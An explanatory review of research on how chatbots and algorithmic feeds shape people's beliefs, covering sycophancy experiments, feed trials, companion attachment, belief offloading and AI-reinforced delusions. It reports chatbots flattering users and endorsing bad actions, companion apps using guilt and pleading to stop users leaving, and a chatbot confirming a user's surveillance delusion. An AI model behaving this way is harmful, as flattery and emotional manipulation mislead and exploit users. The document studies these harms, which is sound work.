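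Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' past or proposed actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plainly bad actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

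In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a chatbot that took their side about as often as commercial ones do, and the rest talked to one that questioned what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because the flattering answers mentioned the other person less often.

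People trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers as higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13 per cent higher. Many described it as objective or fair. In a separate experiment in which people read a single reply, flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Telling readers that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

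Every participant got either agreement or disapproval, because people often took neutral answers as agreement. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the comparison, since the one-point gap combines any increase in certainty caused by flattery with any decrease caused by criticism. The effect on return visits is also less certain than the change in judgement, because participants said they would come back but nobody checked whether they did.

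The models in this research included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family. Much stronger systems have since replaced them, so the 49 per cent figure may not apply to the chatbots people use now. OpenAI said after the failed update that it would add tests for sycophancy before each release. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little commercial incentive to remove flattery, because users prefer it and it brings them back.

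### Addiction as habit and weak self-control

A feed can hold people's attention without flattering them, and time spent is easier to measure than flattery. But time alone cannot show whether a product harms anyone, because people also spend hours on things they are glad to have done. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to estimate how much of their social media use people would not have chosen in advance.

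Their definition of addiction combines habit and imperfect self-control. In their economic model, the appeal of an app today depends partly on a stock of past use, which shrinks over time unless new use replenishes it. Habit alone does no harm, since practising the piano works the same way. Harm arises when people also use the app more today than they planned to yesterday, because the extra use adds to the stock and strengthens the next day's temptation.

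In 2020, economists recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

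To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such a limit. But 78 per cent of those offered the tool set limits that actually restricted them and kept them until the end of the study, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

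Habit makes the long-run effect of weak self-control larger than 22 minutes. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that each extra minute of use leads to 0.54 extra minutes later. Then 22 minutes of unplanned use leads to about 12 more, those lead to about six more, and so on. The total approaches

22 / (1 − 0.54) = 48 minutes a day

I chose 0.54 to match the economists' own estimate, which comes from a more detailed model. They estimate that people with no self-control problems would use these apps for 48 minutes (31 per cent) less each day.

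Individual results varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that weak self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. People who were paid to cut down benefited modestly, reporting better concentration but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

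The 31 per cent figure is an estimate of all unplanned use, whatever its cause. It does not measure how much of that use came from algorithms that learned to hold attention, because every participant used apps that already had them. The participants had also volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic, before short videos took over most feeds. Reweighting the sample to resemble the country's population made the estimate larger.

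### When a platform knows what will look good

A company with data on millions of people can often predict what will attract someone before that person can judge whether it is good. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) worked out when this knowledge helps users and when it harms them. They mention firms that look for moments when customers are vulnerable, but their model is about products that look better than they are.

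Every product in the model is either good or bad, and some of the bad ones are "glossy", which means that their faults stay hidden for a while. Suppose that half the products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. A user tries one for long enough that an ordinary bad product would have shown its faults, and notices none. If the platform picked the product at random, the probability that it is good is

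0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

But a platform that has watched similar customers knows which products are glossy. If it deliberately offers a glossy one, the probability that the product is good is zero, because good products in this model are never glossy. The user still believes the probability is two-thirds. People in the model behave rationally except that they do not realise what the platform knows, so they learn nothing from its choice of what to show them.

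The same knowledge could help users, since the platform could steer them away from glossy products. Whether it helps or harms them depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, selling bad products earns little and users gain from the platform's knowledge. If it lasts, the platform profits by offering glossy products, and users end up worse off than if the platform had known nothing. A larger choice of products then makes matters worse, because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from. Acemoglu and colleagues prove these results for a simplified market and do not measure how often real platforms behave this way.

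### What feeds do to political opinions

Researchers can learn little about how a feed affects people's opinions from the time spent on it, so they have altered feeds and measured opinions directly. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

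Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In 2023, without the company's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Stray and colleagues tested new ways of ranking posts with a browser extension that rearranged what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Depending on the group, it promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, demoted insults, added reliable news, or favoured political posts likely to interest both parties or to defy stereotypes about them.

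| Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ranking switched off | Fell | No detectable change |
| X ranking switched on | Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and news moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right; no clear change in party loyalty or hostility |
| X ranking switched off | Small fall that could be chance | No detectable change |
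| New rankings on three platforms | Down 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, up 0.32 on X | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations |

The shift to the right on X was small but appeared on several issues. Users with the algorithm switched on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. It also led some of them to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. That could explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little.

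Another explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Only 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may have been easier to influence than those who had kept X's default feed. The experiment also does not show whether X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because they held people's attention or for some other reason.

Stray and colleagues found only a tiny fall in hostility. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, which moved hostile political posts down the feed, narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. The newer study found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences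 on the platforms. Its extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

In these experiments, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without changing their views. On X, the new rankings slightly increased the time people spent, while hostility fell across the study. A feed may therefore take up hours of someone's day without changing their politics, and a company could probably make its feed less divisive without losing much of its audience. There is also stronger evidence that feeds create habits than that they change political beliefs, where the effects have been small or absent.

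### Feeds that make their own content

A ranking algorithm can only choose from what people have already posted. With a video generator, a company could make 20 versions of a clip, show each to a thousand people, keep the version they watched longest, and generate 20 variations of it. Human creators already copy whatever ranks well, but they work slowly and may refuse to make something they find distasteful. A company could also generate clips so closely suited to one person's tastes that no human creator would find them worth making. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a larger supply of products that look better than they are harms users when that false impression lasts.

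The AI feeds that companies have released are less advanced than this. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of entirely AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app. In February 2026, it began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, in competition with OpenAI's video app, Sora. People on Vibes still start the creation of a video, either by describing what they want or by altering a video they have seen.

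It is hard to tell how popular Vibes was. Meta reported that people were generating three times as much content in its AI app as a year earlier, but Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* points out that the app had no simple way to make AI videos for most of that year. Punto Informatico's *Vibes di Meta diventa app indipendente, il social di video AI* notes that Meta gave no concrete usage figures and says Sora attracted more curiosity than mass adoption.

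AI videos have spread further on ordinary feeds. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a Kapwing study of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts. Kapwing classed 59 per cent of them as AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have no viewing history, so regular users may see a different share. The study also did not measure how long people watched the videos or whether the videos changed their minds.

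## How attachment and reliance change whom people believe

People who use a chatbot every day may look up its answers elsewhere at first. If the answers keep turning out to be right, they trust it more and check less. This is sensible up to a point, but a good record is weaker evidence than it feels. An adviser that is wrong 5 per cent of the time still has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 answers in a row right (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). The record also comes from questions people were able to check, such as the boiling point of sugar syrup, and they may extend their trust to questions they can't check, such as whether a partner's behaviour is normal. Once they have stopped checking, they don't find out about new mistakes, so those mistakes don't lower their trust.

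Someone may also believe a chatbot because they are fond of it. Emotional attachment to a chatbot and reliance on its judgement often occur together, but either can exist alone. A man might miss his AI companion all day and never ask it about politics, while an accountant might accept a chatbot's reading of a tax rule without feeling anything for it. Barnes's imagined companion would influence people mainly through attachment, and the imagined assistant mainly through reliance. Making a chatbot's manner colder might weaken the influence that comes from attachment but would do little about the influence that comes from reliance.

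### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers have studied attachment more than reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

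The random assignment most clearly affected how long people used ChatGPT. Those given the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, 42 per cent longer than the 4.4 minutes of those who typed.

In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how long anyone talked. They adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, which helps, but a break-up in the second week, for example, might well have made someone lonelier and led them to use ChatGPT more.

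Over the whole trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used voice mode reported slightly less loneliness and dependence than those who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. Matching people on time weakens this comparison because it undoes part of the random assignment. Voice mode itself made people stay longer, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably keener on chatbots than someone who talked for six minutes.

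Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than choosing their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. One possible explanation is that people come to depend on a chatbot because it is useful, not only because they confide in it. People who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, but they rated their trust only at the end of the study, so the dependence may have come first. Strong dependence was unusual, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

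### Wanting more and enjoying it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, directly varied a chatbot's warmth. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that is added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

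They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on 100-point scales.

| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold |
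|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| They felt understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on the AI between conversations | +2.7 |
| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 |

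Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, people's sadness when conversations ended increased, and it did so faster with the warm versions, even though they felt less and less understood.

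However, sadness is only a rough measure of wanting, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end of the trial, participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44 per cent did, with no clear average difference between the warm and cold versions.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell. That share means little by itself, because everyone was placed in one of four categories and small random changes could put a person in any of them. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional matters, it was one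 extra person for every 11.

Attachment peaked at a warmth of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the warmest version, which put some people off. The median model that companies released in 2025 scored 0.28, so making such a model somewhat warmer would bring it closer to the level that produced the most attachment.

Using a warm version of the AI for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. It improved their mood just after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Discussing emotional matters left people with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than discussing politics did.

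The most interesting result about people's beliefs is in the last row of the table. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious, although most still thought they were not. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such change. This is good experimental evidence that a relationship can change a belief through repeated contact. But the belief was about AI, and people's reliance on the chatbot's advice and information rose much less than their affection for it, so someone who regards a chatbot as a friend may still ignore its opinions on other subjects, such as immigration.

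### When users try to leave

Some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user 200 times on each of six popular apps. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases on average, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, so a companion app can work without such replies. The audit does not establish whether the other companies intended them, or whether their models learned them from training or from the role-play characters that users create.

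The researchers then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
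| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protesting that the person was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it existed only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the other replies mostly made them angry, which led them to send a few sharp messages. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that people continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43 per cent the person answered politely. One participant told the chatbot to take care of itself. The manipulative replies fit the earlier description of exploiting a weakness, because they keep people talking by using their good manners towards someone who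 seems hurt, which are normally a virtue.

The effect amounted to about a minute, and the people tested had only just met the chatbot. The same plea might be more powerful, or more irritating, after a longer relationship. A further experiment found that these tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Chatbots also have no opportunity to use them in most conversations. In records of three chatbots, users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, although they did so more often in long ones.

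### Relief from loneliness

Companions also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, apparently because they felt heard. A randomised trial in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders found that a generative AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, but many patients do face one as their alternative.

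These benefits are compatible with the British trial, which found none. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of adults, many of whom were not very lonely, and used a general-purpose model instead of one built for therapy. Among people who already use companion apps, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, but this is a correlation, and people with few friends have more reason to use a companion.

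### Letting an AI form a belief

A person who feels nothing for a chatbot can still let it do their thinking. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions for it:

1. **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI system produced.
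2. **Formation.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief lasts and goes on guiding the person in other situations.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with their partner. The chatbot helps with the wording but also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user concludes that their partner does not respect them, starts an argument, and interprets the partner's later behaviour the same way. If the chatbot had helped only with the wording, this would have been just cognitive offloading, like saving a phone number instead of memorising it. The paper formally requires all three conditions but also counts cases that meet only the first two. Since it treats offloading as a matter of degree, the third condition is best read as the point where the belief has become entrenched.

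Offloading can be intentional, as when someone asks a chatbot what to think about a policy, or unintentional, as in the quarrel. It can be assisted, with the person questioning the AI, or automated, with the person accepting a finished conclusion. Its effects may be limited to one belief or spread to many. This spread is more dangerous when the original belief is about whom to trust. If someone accepts a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable, they will form hundreds of beliefs from those sources, including on subjects they never discuss with the chatbot.

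None of this applies to a person who asks an AI for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decides. Guingrich and colleagues call that delegation, because the person hands over the research but still makes the decision.

They also distinguish offloading from ordinary reliance on an expert. They argue that a human expert passes on a belief that somebody holds, whereas an AI system generates or frames one that the user would not have reached alone. This distinction is not very convincing, since a patient could not have reached a doctor's diagnosis alone either, and a patient who accepts the diagnosis and lives by it meets all three conditions.

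Two other points in the paper distinguish the cases better. Most users consult one of a few models, so a single update could move the beliefs of millions of people in the same direction, whereas thousands of doctors make different errors, which partly cancel out. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations also tends to give answers that fit what the user has already said, which makes it a poor source of second opinions.

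The paper is conceptual and has no data on how common offloading is. The students showed uptake when they kept accepting answers from an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, but only within one session.

Relying on an AI also doesn't always leave people with worse beliefs. People who were talked out of conspiracy theories by an AI relied on it and learned something, as did the California voters who used BallotBot. Whether long reliance makes people better or worse at judging claims on their own is a separate question. To answer it, a trial would have to take the AI away at the end and test people without it.

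### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work outside Anthropic. By their definition, an AI disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

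A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the person's beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
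| Signs that the person had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the person had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

The first figure is about one conversation in 1,300, which would mean 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

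In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude emphatically agreed with users' suspicions more often than it made things up, which it rarely did. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that relatives and government agencies were watching them. Users then added to their stories and came back for more agreement. Other users sent romantic messages that Claude had written, and some later regretted it because the words did not sound like them.

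Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Both factors were more strongly associated with harm than the user's vulnerability or general dependence. This is the most direct evidence from ordinary use that people who love or revere a chatbot are more likely to be misled by it. But it is a correlation, and people who are already losing touch with reality may be more likely to call a chatbot "Master".

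Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. This makes sense because people who send a message that goes badly have a reason to complain, while people who adopt a false belief don't realize it is false.

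The ratings are also observational, since they come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging answer. Still, the ratings suggest that training on user approval, which has already produced sycophancy, would not reliably remove this problem. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

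### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

In the worst cases, a person develops a delusion, a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a theory in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, much as two people in a close relationship can share a delusion. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that it is not an established diagnosis.

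Case reports usually describe people who had other problems besides their chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several influences on the patient, not the primary cause.

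Larger collections reveal patterns, but not how common the problem is:

- **Danish patient records.** Psychiatrists searched the notes of one region's psychiatric services for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that they found 126 patients, 38 of whom had possibly been harmed, including 11 whose delusions had worsened.
- **Reports to a support group.** Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the belief. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Only 6 per cent of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, though many were too brief to be a reliable guide.
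- **Chat logs.** Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had suffered such episodes. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed love or friendship.

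The last two collections both found people through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. Neither had a comparison group of ordinary users, whose chatbots may flatter them nearly as often. Many of the harms in the 185 accounts began in mid-2025, soon after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the number of chatbot users was also growing fast.

It is also hard to know whether a better reply would have helped. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that contradicting a delusion often fails. A person whose chatbot agreed with their delusion might therefore not have recovered if it had disagreed. AI systems have successfully rebutted conspiracy theories, but this may not work with delusions, because most people who believe in a conspiracy theory are not ill and can still respond to evidence.

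OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the first figure is about 560,000 people. It counts them regardless of what caused their symptoms, and a product with that many users would have many with psychosis even if it had no effect on their mental health. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the figure does not distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

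Rare conditions are also difficult to count because a few errors can greatly distort the total. OpenAI warns that its methods flag some people wrongly. If they wrongly flagged just 5 of every 10,000 healthy users, those errors would account for 5 of the 7 users flagged per 10,000. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow a large group of people from before they became ill, and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who weren't heavy users.

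## Why both exposure and isolation threaten independent belief

A parent who reads about companion apps that try to keep users from leaving and chatbots that reinforce delusions may well decide to keep the family away from all of it. In *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that AI will make such withdrawal both more reasonable and much easier. He fears that some communities will then isolate themselves permanently and keep whatever false beliefs they hold at the time. He considers this future plausible but does not confidently predict it.

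### A future in which AI has mostly gone well

Shlegeris names four dangers and supposes that the world avoids all of them:

1. AI systems do not seize power. They do roughly what people want.
2. No person or small group uses AI to seize power either, so power stays about as widely spread as it is now.
3. People who lose their jobs to AI do not fall into poverty, because taxes on AI companies pay for a basic income.
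4. No central authority settles how far AI may help people protect their beliefs from change. Governments neither force every AI to show its users a range of views nor allow completely closed worlds, and something like today's loose norms continues.

The fourth assumption matters most, because a government that regulated this closely could prevent much of what follows.

Even in this fairly lucky world, Shlegeris expects contact with outsiders to become more dangerous. AI systems that produce media can try out provocative ideas much faster than human writers, so culture will change faster. It will also splinter, because small movements today rarely have enough talented writers and film-makers to hold their members' attention, and AI would make up for the shortage.

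Manipulating a specific person would also become cheap. As an invented example, suppose a con artist spends $2,000 worth of time studying each target and succeeds once in 100 attempts. Each success then has to bring in more than $200,000 to make a profit, so only rich people are worth targeting. If an AI can do the same work for $2, each success has to bring in only a little over $200, and nearly everyone becomes worth targeting. Shlegeris imagines that anyone who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing.

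Meanwhile, isolation would get easier. Parents who want to shield their children from mainstream culture now have to vet books and websites, find other textbooks and live near like-minded families. AI could write them ten thousand novels that share their values and are as gripping as the bestsellers. It could teach their children calculus to a university standard and never mention evolution, and it could read every message the children receive. People who grow up in isolated communities also often earn less, because they lack the qualifications and contacts that good jobs require. That would no longer matter if nobody needed to work. If people also stop dying of old age, the church elders who set a community's rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

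Some of these premises already have evidence behind them, while others are only forecasts.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Products can hold people's attention for longer than they would choose | Good evidence from experiments, although feeds have changed political beliefs little or not at all |
| AI makes it cheap for a community to produce its own media | Partial. AI-generated videos are already abundant, but nobody has measured whether such material keeps people in a community |
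| Everyone will face skilled manipulation designed for them personally | Mostly a forecast. Personal data have added little to AI persuasion in most experiments |
| People prefer an AI that agrees with them | Short experiments support this for personal disputes, but did not test religious or political identity |
| Filters and monitoring can keep members from leaving | A forecast |
| People will not need to work or die of old age | Assumptions about a distant future |

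There is therefore stronger evidence that AI products draw people in than that AI can manipulate people individually. Individual manipulation is what makes the outside world so frightening in the scenario, and fear of it could lead a community to seal itself off whether or not the danger was real.

### The pastor's question

Shlegeris's main example is set within a year of AI systems becoming able to do AI research by themselves. A pastor asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to the congregation. The AI answers that the members will grow more faithful over time if they deliberately use AI to defend their faith, and will lose their religion if they don't. The pastor asks for advice, and the AI gives a detailed plan with content filters, lessons that inoculate young people against doubt, and monitoring systems. Some of the congregation follow the plan and keep their faith through the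 upheaval and long afterwards.

Nobody in this story lies or means any harm. The AI answers the question it was asked with a forecast that may well be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the members would lose their faith. Feeds might wear down their attention, strangers might manipulate them, or they might meet good arguments against their beliefs. A filter protects their ability to think for themselves if it blocks manipulation, but damages it if it blocks good arguments. The pastor has little reason to ask which it would be, because either one would empty the church and the same plan prevents both.

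Unlike their children, the adults who accept the plan have some idea of what they are giving up. The children may grow up approving of the filters, but their approval would be worth no more than that of Harriet, the wife whose upbringing taught her to be content with her subservience.

Many of Shlegeris's acquaintances are more hopeful. They expect that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, and would eventually end their isolation from the outside world. In effect, they trust most people to choose idealised deliberation, the thinking a person or community would do with enough time, information and freedom from manipulation.

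Shlegeris thinks his friends are assuming that everyone is like them. They have organised their lives around following arguments wherever they lead, and most people have not. When a belief at the core of someone's identity conflicts with a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed", he expects them to keep the belief and drop the principle. A devout Christian who hears that a superintelligent AI considers the faith unfounded will abandon the AI, perhaps for an equally capable one that will disagree with the first.

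He offers no data for this, and the existing evidence is mixed. People who discussed their conflicts with a flattering chatbot trusted it more and said they were more likely to come back, which fits his view. But Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that how much harm such a chatbot does depends on what would have happened without it. It may do much more harm to someone who would otherwise have asked a sceptical friend than to someone whose neighbours all agree with them anyway.

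On the other hand, many people who believed in conspiracy theories became less sure of their beliefs after an AI rebutted them for eight minutes, even when researchers had warned that the AI would try to change their minds. But these people had already agreed to take part in a study, and few of them risked losing a congregation by giving up the belief. The experiments did not test Shlegeris's claim, which is about whether people would agree to hear the argument at all.

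### How fear of rivals spreads isolation

The pastor acts alone, but communities also react to one another. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes observes that religions and political movements compete for members, and that the ones that grow tend to tell their members to recruit others and hold on to their beliefs. Two things have limited this: ideas that fit the facts have some advantage over ideas that don't, and children copy their parents' beliefs imperfectly. Persuasive AI would weaken both limits, since a group could keep its members whatever the facts were.

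Each group would then have more reason to fear its rivals' AI. Parents would try harder to make sure their children saw only material that matched the family's beliefs, and groups that didn't take such precautions would lose members to groups that did. Barnes thinks that in an extreme case this could produce "isolated ideological clades" (a clade is a branch of the family tree in biology). These groups would find it hard to cooperate or to think through moral questions together. The other extreme outcome is a stable authoritarian state, in which one group controls the persuasion.

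A moderate change in how many children stay can decide whether a group grows or dies out. Suppose that couples in a community have three children on average, that 60 per cent of the children stay and marry within it, and that nobody joins from outside. Each generation is then

3/2 × 0.6 = 0.9

times as large as the one before. If tutors and filters raise the share who stay to 90 per cent, the figure becomes 1.35. After five generations, a community of 1,000 people would have shrunk to about 590 in the first case and grown to about 4,480 in the second. Whether its beliefs are true makes no difference to the calculation.

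Growth of this kind would affect outsiders too. Shlegeris points out that if every new person gets a vote, power will pass to whoever has the most descendants. Societies might therefore give votes only to people who were alive when AI transformed the world, but then members of today's closed communities could remain a voting bloc forever.

There is some evidence that parents would want tools like these. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about a quarter of people in Britain said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party, a clear increase since 2008. In the United States, about 40 per cent said they would be upset. But people can dislike the politics of their child's spouse without wanting to isolate the child, and Barnes found no clear fall in marriages across party lines.

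Barnes is also wary of the whole subject, because most past alarms about people losing their grip on the truth seem to have been mistaken and social media probably has not increased polarisation. People also profess strange beliefs to show which group they belong to, without acting on them. Of the three futures Barnes sketched in 2021, only the pessimistic one includes almost completely isolated groups. In that future, people need protective filters to stay sane, and a short video might be able to "mind-hack" its viewers. No effect measured in the persuasion experiments comes close to that. In the middle future, people become more polarised and segregated, but AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than the schools that authoritarian states already run.

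### Learning and manipulation happen in the same conversations

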